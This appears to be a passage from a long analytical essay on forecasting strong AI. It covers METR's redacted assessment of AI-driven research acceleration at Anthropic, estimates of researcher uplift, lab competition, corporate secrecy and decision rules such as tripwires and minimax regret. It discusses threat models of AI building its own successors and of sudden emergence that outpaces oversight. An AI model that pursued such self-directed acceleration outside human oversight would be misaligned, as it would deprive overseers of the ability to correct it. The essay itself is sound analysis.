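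So the change of direction was reasonable, the team was too confident in August, and it is too early to say whether the November revision was the right size. We know this much only because the team publishes its probabilities, whereas most people who discuss when strong AI will arrive have never given a number that others could check.

Mowshowitz wrote on 18 November that many other people were reconsidering their dates because of METR's report. The next day, Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Ten people who change their minds after reading the same report provide roughly as much new evidence as one, because they will all be wrong if METR has overestimated the speed-up.

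The November forecast will be easy to check unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume that developers won't, but urge them to in the same post. If developers do slow down and there is no superhuman AI researcher by the start of 2028, nobody will know whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence a prediction can have on the event it predicts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he also made a deeper argument against forecasting history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that we can't predict by rational or scientific methods what we will know in the future, so we can't predict the future course of history.

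The argument depends mostly on its second step. If someone could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in 2040, the discovery would already have been made. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the example of a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction he has to describe a wheel, and in doing so he invents it. Popper thought the same limit applied to machines, and that no calculating machine could predict its own future results by scientific methods. A very capable AI would therefore be no better able to predict its own discoveries than people are to predict theirs.

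Popper thought this ruled out forecasts about society only so far as the outcome depends on new knowledge. A lot about AI depends on other things, such as chips, which companies order years ahead, and data centres, which take time to build.

People can also predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work will reliably reach the goal, from "insight", where success needs an unexpected idea. They think people can forecast grind quite well, citing the steady improvement of computer chips. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when they wrote in 2014. They ask how anyone would predict when it will be solved. They argue that predicted dates for strong AI are much less reliable if building it is about as hard as proving the hypothesis.

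But discoveries can be more predictable in large numbers than one at a time. Suppose that an open problem has a one in ten chance of being solved each year. The chance that it is solved in the first year is about the same as the chance that it is still open after 22 years, so a forecast for that problem is almost useless. If there are a thousand such problems and their solutions don't depend on one another, a forecaster who knows none of the solutions can still predict that about 100 will be solved in the first year. The number will usually be between 80 and 120.

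How far Popper's argument applies therefore depends on how strong AI comes about. Hanson expects it to take thousands of small improvements, in which case the surprises along the way may largely cancel out and a trend can be a fair guide to the date. But if it takes one missing idea, as Byrnes believes, no survey or trend can show in which year somebody will have it. Slow development is thus easier to forecast than sudden emergence, and forecasters who rely on trends will tend to predict it even if strong AI is going to emerge suddenly.

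The example's assumption that the problems are independent could also be wrong. A better method of doing AI research would make every problem on the list more likely to be solved, and Todd's mathematics forecasts went wrong in much the same way. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, though most forecasters had expected it to take decades to solve one.

Popper's argument doesn't support people who are sure that strong AI is far away. Anyone who says it won't arrive before 2050 because it needs a fundamental new idea is also making a prediction about future knowledge, namely that nobody will have the idea in the next 24 years.

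## What measurements inside AI companies show

Nobody can know in advance what AI researchers will discover. But people inside an AI company can measure how fast its models are improving and how much AI is helping. Outsiders usually learn only what the company chooses to publish, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown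 calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. AI companies do, however, give it free use of their models.

Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staff numbers, and measurements from both pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

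METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions, but not what the missing evidence was. That evidence might not be conclusive anyway, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

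Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. One reason to trust it is that METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### About twice the earlier pace

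Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

Outsiders can examine only the evidence from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In twelve months, Anthropic would have made slightly over thirteen months of progress at the earlier rate if the true figure is 1.1, and almost three years' worth if it is 2.9.

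The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

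Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which lowers the baseline. If progress in that period was 20 per cent below its normal pace, a true speed-up of 1.5 times would be measured as about 1.9 times.

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and then returned to its old pace. This reading can still be defended using public models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that it is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper line. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

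### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is a subjective guess that METR calls very uncertain. Taken literally, 80 per cent of a doubling means that AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast.

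Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff mostly described AI as helping people with their research, though they also saw early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training.

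Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more than the estimate of present speed, because bottlenecks determine whether growth fades or explodes in most of the mathematical models. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### Cotra's route to a tenfold labour uplift

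If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate the labour uplift, or how many times faster researchers do their own work because of AI. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

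1. Ability grows through more training compute and better software, and she assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Software must then supply all of the extra progress. If it used to supply half of the total, it now has to improve three times as fast. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
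2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally and that experiment compute also stayed on its old trend. Research output then rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times faster.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at roughly the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift is about ten.

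To see why the third step matters, suppose research effort had to triple every year to keep software improving at the old rate. Keeping it improving twice as fast would require effort to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips would still supply only a threefold increase, so AI would have to supply another threefold increase every year. The step from "four to nine" up to "ten" is a judgement, though, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

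The result depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. The table applies the first two steps to different values for AI's effect on overall progress.

| How much AI multiplies overall progress | Labour uplift if software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | Labour uplift if it supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

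At the bottom of METR's range, AI would help a researcher about as much as doubling their working speed, which few people in the industry would find surprising. The figure at the top of the range is hard to believe. The estimates of the speed of progress vary by a factor of a little over two, but the resulting estimates of how much AI is helping vary by a factor of about ten.

Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as researchers doing ten days' worth of thinking, reading and meetings in one day. She stresses that this is more than each would gain from a team of ten, because ten people never get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

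She is somewhat reassured that her estimate matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer in October was about twelve times. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he had become much less comfortable with that position. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) disputes both the size of the uplift and the conclusions people draw from it.

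Tadepalli doubts Cotra's assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to have done so. Using a model by Greenblatt, he estimates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

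That seems a strong point, but some of the extra compute would result from AI's help, since Anthropic would have moved it because its researchers had become more productive. Moving compute would also be harder to repeat than using better models to build their successors, because a company has only so many chips it can shift from customers to experiments.

Tadepalli's next objection concerns the polls. In his earlier explainer, he found that a sevenfold uplift was enough for AI to multiply progress by about 1.6. He now thinks such an uplift has absurd implications, because it would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers, or lose 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. The 98 per cent figure follows if useful research output grows with the square root of staff size, because working seven times faster is then worth as much as having 49 times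 as many people.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30 per cent of compute or 40 per cent of headcount. On Tadepalli's assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. He expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

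Asking people about trade-offs probably measures uplift better than an emoji poll does, because they have to imagine losing something they value. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025 that could already do a lot of programming. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.8 times as fast as they were without AI, and the newest models made them another 1.3 times as fast, the full uplift would be about 2.3 times. OpenAI may also be getting less help from its models than Anthropic gets.

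Other research gives good reasons to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They were using much weaker models, and many had little practice with them. A later study, METR (2026), understated the benefit of AI because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and those were the tasks on which AI helped most.

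Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May also reported larger gains in speed than in value. They said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that an engineer can now build in an hour instead of a day.

Tadepalli's figures don't easily explain a doubling, however. If extra experiment compute speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, AI's help by 1.11, and the two effects roughly multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR found about that speedup when it included other developers' models. If progress has in fact doubled, something else must explain the rest, and in Greenblatt's model a sevenfold labour uplift would be about enough. So the disagreement over how much AI helps is partly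 about whether Anthropic's progress really has doubled.

Tadepalli's opening objection would hold even if Cotra's whole calculation were right. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. The AI Futures Project, which shortened its forecasts because of METR's findings, treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at almost everything as more of the same research. People who expect strong AI much later usually reject that step because they think, as Reed does, that AI will lack the data to learn other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't examined it closely. METR's findings can't settle the question, because they mainly concern tasks with clear answers.

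### What each side should expect to see

Some of these disagreements should shrink as new information comes out.

| Observation | If AI's help is driving the speed-up | If compute and other inputs explain most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores during 2027 | The pace climbs well above twice the old rate | The pace stays where it is or falls back |
| Anthropic's experiment compute since late 2025 | Close to its earlier trend | Far above its earlier trend |
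| What Anthropic's researchers would give up to keep their best AI | Around 90 per cent of their compute, for a tenfold uplift | Closer to the 30 per cent that OpenAI's researchers gave |
| Companies whose AI helps them less | They fall further behind each quarter | They keep up if they have enough chips |

Anthropic could answer the questions about compute and trade-offs now, since it has the records and the staff. The other two questions will take months to answer, and outsiders can see only how rival companies fare. A fast pace in 2027 would also be ambiguous if Anthropic bought many chips before then.

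Whether ability at AI research carries over to other work needs a different test. If it does, models should soon get much better at jobs such as running a business or judging a philosophical argument, without years of practice in each. If it doesn't, AI research could become largely automatic while models improve slowly at those jobs, and each side would be partly right for a while.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

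Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in the spring, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. Anthropic admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

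Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code overstates the gain in researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. If coding and other work contribute equally, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The estimate hardly changes when he varies how well one kind of work can replace the other, because if code had become both very easy to produce and very valuable, researchers would have written far more than eight times as much.

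AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. He settles on roughly 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree and give more weight to code nobody needed.

Kwa also estimated that AI would double the speed of research once the uplift reached about 3.5, whereas Cotra's figure is ten. Most of the gap arises because Kwa's estimate is for doubling research output, while Cotra's is for doubling overall progress, which requires software to improve two and a half to three times as fast. With Kwa's weights for labour and compute, that takes an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4. The rest of the gap arises because ideas become harder to find.

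In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams had estimated their own output at about four times what it would be without AI. Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, explains that if this were true, Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and staff who could somehow fit four hours of work into every hour. He thought this very unlikely. If the March answers were too high by the ratio of 4 to Kwa's 2.5, and the October polls were too high by the same proportion, the October uplift would be about 7.5. That is a rough guess, because the two groups answered different questions in different ways.

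The experiments in *When AI builds itself* are more informative than the polls because they use a fixed standard. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the 52-fold speedup is no reason to expect real training to become 52 times cheaper.

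In another test, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

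How well models choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in their records when a person had taken a wrong turn, then asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, compared their answers with the person's choices. It rated the model's choice better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. But in 127 cases where the person had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time, so doing better where people went wrong doesn't necessarily mean a model is ready to replace their judgement.

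Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its own successors. It thinks the evidence points to the second, but it has already run into a limit, because its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. Claude also reviews code, and Anthropic found that Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

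### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more about which tasks its agents can finish than about the overall speed of its progress. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research under a person's direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress would probably rise less than its measures of coding and experiments.

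A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but they failed 75 per cent of the time at writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models.

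To see how such rates could affect a researcher's speed, suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person has to do the whole task alone if the agent fails. At a 23 per cent success rate, the task takes the person an average of two hours and 34 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The speed-up is 1.6 times at 46 per cent and 3.4 times at 79 per cent. The doubling since March would therefore have a fairly modest effect, but each further gain of the same size would increase the person's speed by more than the last.

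The real effect could be larger, because an agent's failed attempt often contains something useful and a researcher can run several agents at once. It could also be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep the least suitable ones. The 46 per cent is a share of delegated tasks only, and may be very different from the share of all research that AI can do.

OpenAI researchers use the agents heavily, which suggests that they find them useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays much less than list price for its own models, and staff who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise. But the company could have sold that computing power or used it for something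 else.

OpenAI's figures look more like gradual improvement than an explosion. They are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic if Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, or if a doubling of progress needs less help from AI than Cotra thinks. Nobody has measured both companies the same way.

### Whether one company is pulling away

If AI's help is now the main source of progress, the company with the best internal models should improve fastest and extend its lead. Before 2026, leading models gained about fifteen points a year on Epoch's index. If two companies were level in October 2025 and only one then doubled its pace, it would have been about fifteen points ahead a year later.

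Public models showed no such gap. In the comparison Lee reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Perhaps OpenAI sped up about as much as Anthropic did, or Anthropic's lead is in models it hasn't released. The doubling could also be an overestimate. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the gap would have been only six points.

Google DeepMind's recovery is harder to reconcile with one company pulling far ahead of the rest. Earlier in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its compute. Tadepalli also thought only OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing for the lead, because he expected their better internal models to keep them ahead. He now counts DeepMind as a leader again because its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models have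 done extremely well on benchmarks. Six months earlier, its best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was far behind Mythos Preview.

DeepMind's own results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If DeepMind caught up with less help from AI, compute, data and human skill must still matter a lot. Google's enormous supply of its own chips may explain much of how DeepMind caught up. DeepMind may also have learned from methods that others developed first, as Christiano would expect.

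Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models, but he takes the narrower gap between public models as evidence that self-improvement has not yet decided the winner. The gap is fairly good evidence about the first half of 2026, when today's public models were in development. It is much weaker evidence about the last few months, because the effects of a faster pace take time to reach customers.

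Revenue could also put one company ahead of the others. In May, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, after a year the faster-growing one would have 2.5 to 3.3 times the other's revenue and could buy more chips. But tenfold growth can't last long, and Google can pay for its AI from its other businesses.

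For now, the models that anyone can test from at least three companies are close in ability. This is evidence that no single developer had pulled far ahead by early or mid-2026. A large lead could still open after that, and sudden emergence would begin in the models that outsiders can't compare.

### What secrecy does to outside forecasts

The acceleration surprised even well-informed outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration either. Greenblatt's model may have been reasonable, but he had no access to the measurements he needed to check whether its inputs were out of date.

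Companies also tell the public less than they know. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, in a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions were accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a speed-up well below twofold.

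That difference affected a judgement about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

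Such delays leave outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. If the public sees a model three months after the company's staff start using it, outsiders are three months of ordinary progress behind. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same delay leaves them six months of ordinary progress behind, and if it becomes four times as fast, a year. An outside forecaster can assume that the best unreleased model is better than the best public one, but has to guess how much better.

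A forecaster also can't tell whether a lack of public evidence means nothing is happening. If a company discovered the kind of new method Byrnes describes, it would have strong commercial reasons to remove every mention of it from an outside assessment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could learn from the details how to go faster. That is a fair concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But a company could still publish what its researchers would trade for their best AI, since rivals couldn't copy any methods from the answer.

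METR also had access to only one company, Anthropic, which had volunteered. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in September its head, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A finding of fast progress might attract investors and support his warning, but METR controlled its own conclusions, which makes it less likely that either motive affected them. Companies that refuse such access may differ from Anthropic in ways that outsiders cannot judge.

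Secrecy also limits what insiders can predict. Anthropic's managers know how fast their own unreleased models are improving but can only guess about those at OpenAI and Google, so they may be little better than anyone else at judging which company is ahead.

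## How to choose actions when the odds are disputed

Companies and governments will have to decide how to prepare before anyone can settle the odds. In a conversation Patel published on 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 to 20 per cent, which Patel gives as about 20.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could drive the explosion, with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the real world. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to call that likely, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it will probably happen once AI research is fully automated. They agree that the world needs a workable plan under either estimate.

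Whether people with such different odds should take the same action depends on how bad each action would be if it proved wrong. Four well-known methods can help them choose without first agreeing on probabilities, and one small example can illustrate all four.

### An invented decision

Suppose a government can prepare fully now, prepare in stages, or wait. In the staged plan, it starts with cheap measures and decides in advance which observations, called tripwires, will commit it to doing more. The losses in the table are made up, and higher numbers are worse.

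| Plan | Sudden emergence soon | Fast but visible growth | Slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Prepare in stages with tripwires | 60 | 10 | 9 |
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 0 |

If development is slow, waiting does no harm because the government can still prepare later, and full preparation is mostly wasted. If strong AI emerges suddenly, full preparation protects best, because the staged plan would have only its first measures in place. If growth is fast but visible, the staged plan's tripwires work, and its later measures fit the technology better because the government waited to choose them.

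### Expected loss under several sets of odds

The standard method multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results. The statistician Savage (1972) gave the classic defence of it in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He uses personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something, so the method works even for events that happen only once. People who disagree about the odds can repeat the calculation with each set.

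Here are the results with sudden emergence at 20 per cent and at 50 per cent, and the remaining probability split equally between the other two scenarios.

| Plan | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 24 | 30 |
| Prepare in stages | 19.6 | 34.75 |
| Wait | 40 | 62.5 |

Waiting does worst under both Erdil's odds and Kokotajlo's, so people who accept either can agree to start preparing. They would still disagree about how much to do now. Compared with the staged plan, full preparation reduces the loss by 20 if emergence is sudden and increases it by an average of 10.5 otherwise. The two plans are equal when sudden emergence has a probability of 10.5/30.5, or about 34 per cent. The government therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 34 per cent.

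That threshold depends on how people split the remaining probability. It is 20 per cent if they give all of the remainder to fast but visible growth, and 44 per cent if they give it all to slow development. Waiting is the best plan only when slow development has a probability above about 82 per cent. Someone who took Erdil's lower figure of 10 per cent for sudden emergence and gave the other 90 per cent to slow development would therefore do best to wait.

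An intelligence explosion also need not be sudden emergence, since several companies could go through it in view of one another. Suppose Kokotajlo's 50 per cent is split equally between sudden emergence and fast but visible growth, and the remaining 50 per cent goes to slow development. The staged plan then has an expected loss of 22, compared with 26.25 for full preparation, so high odds of an explosion are not enough to justify full preparation.

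People can also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be. Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo differed about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and about how far the good behaviour of today's systems is evidence of this. Two people who both gave sudden emergence a 50 per cent chance might still choose different plans if only one of them expected it to turn out fairly well.

### Least maximum regret

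*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) discusses a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Sudden emergence soon | Fast but visible growth | Slow development | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
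| Prepare in stages | 20 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Wait | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The staged plan is the best choice by a small margin. It is never more than 20 worse than what the government would have chosen with perfect foresight.

An odd weakness of the rule is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes an immediate worldwide halt, with losses of 10, 60 and 90. Nobody would choose it at either 20 or 50 per cent. But it lowers the best possible loss under sudden emergence from 40 to 10, which raises the largest regret to 30 for full preparation and 50 for the staged plan. The rule now favours full preparation, although neither plan has changed.

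*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarises other faults that Savage himself described. The rule can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and members can get the result they want by lying about the weight they give to each future. By 1972 Savage was calling minimax rules, the family this one belongs to, "ill-founded". The rule is still useful as a check, because anyone choosing a plan with a very large regret needs a good reason to rule out the scenario that causes it.

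### How much rests on one number

The staged plan's loss of 60 under sudden emergence depends on whether the tripwires lead to action in time. The table holds every other loss fixed.

| Staged plan's loss if emergence is sudden | Its largest regret | Plan with least regret | Probability of sudden emergence at which full preparation becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | Stages | 51% |
| 60 | 20 | Stages | 34% |
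| 70 | 30 | Full | 26% |
| 80 | 40 | Full | 21% |
| 100 | 60 | Full | 15% |

At 50, someone who gives sudden emergence a 50 per cent chance would find the two plans almost equal. At 100, where the tripwires are useless, even someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance should prepare fully. So if Erdil and Kokotajlo learned how well tripwires work, they could end up with the same plan without changing their odds.

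Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to challenge it for years, yet no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, and they argue about what a result means when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer milestones that lead officials to reassess their plans over ones that set off a response automatically. One example is AI automating more than half of AI research.

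If the loss is 60 when the government acts on its tripwire and 100 when it doesn't, a one in four chance of inaction raises the average loss to 70. At that level, a different plan has the least regret.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Lempert and his co-authors developed robust decision making at RAND for problems under deep uncertainty. By this they mean that people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Most analysis starts by predicting the future and then finds the best plan for it. Lempert and colleagues start with a plan and look for futures that would ruin it:

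1. The people involved list the possible actions, the things they can't control and the ways they would judge success. They often need several models of how these connect, because they disagree about that too.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds to millions of plausible futures.
3. It searches for futures in which a promising plan does much worse than the alternatives.
4. People use what it finds to change the plan, usually by making it respond to new information, and then search again.

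The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures and by most people's values, even if it isn't the best in any of those futures. Analysts bring in probabilities late, if at all. Those who do use them should ask how different the odds would have to be to change the conclusion, as with the 34 per cent threshold in the invented example.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No plan with fixed actions was robust. A plan with a "safety valve" did better. In climate policy, this means an environmental target that loosens if meeting it becomes too expensive. They then looked for the futures in which this plan did worst, to identify the remaining risks.

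A small search of the same kind can test the staged plan. Suppose outsiders learn about a new model three months after the company's staff do, and the government needs six months to act. The plan then fails if AI goes from the tripwire to a dangerous level in less than nine months. In November 2026, METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would take about seven months to reach the dangerous level from a tripwire set two doublings below it, which is too little time for the plan to work. A tripwire set three doublings below would allow almost eleven months, which is enough.

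But if each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, three doublings take only 8.8 months and the plan fails again. Setting the tripwire one doubling earlier would give the government 10.6 months. It would also cause more false alarms, which matter most if development is slow, so the government has to weigh the extra time against them when it chooses where to put the tripwire.

The method's main risk is that the computer searches too narrow a range of futures. Lempert and colleagues say it is safer to include some impossible futures than to leave out one that turns out to matter, since people can remove the impossible ones later. For AI, someone has to add sudden emergence to the range on purpose, because models of smooth growth leave it out.

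Mowshowitz applies a similar test without a computer. He thinks it is somewhat less likely than not that an AI system will be able to take over AI research in 2027. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Keeping options open

The classic treatment of irreversible choices is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses.

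In *Shaping the Future* (2005), Popper, Lempert and Bankes recommend policies designed to adapt as circumstances change. They observe that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing or to take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

The invented losses give a rough idea of how much it is worth to learn more before committing. If the government could find out which scenario was coming, it would pick the best plan for that scenario and lose 40, 10 or 0, depending on the scenario. Its expected loss would then be 12 at a probability of 20 per cent and 22.5 at 50 per cent. These are 7.6 and 7.5 lower, respectively, than the expected losses from the best plan chosen without that knowledge. People who disagree strongly about the odds can therefore agree almost exactly on how much better evidence is worth. Real measurements would be worth less, because they are imperfect and may arrive too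 late.

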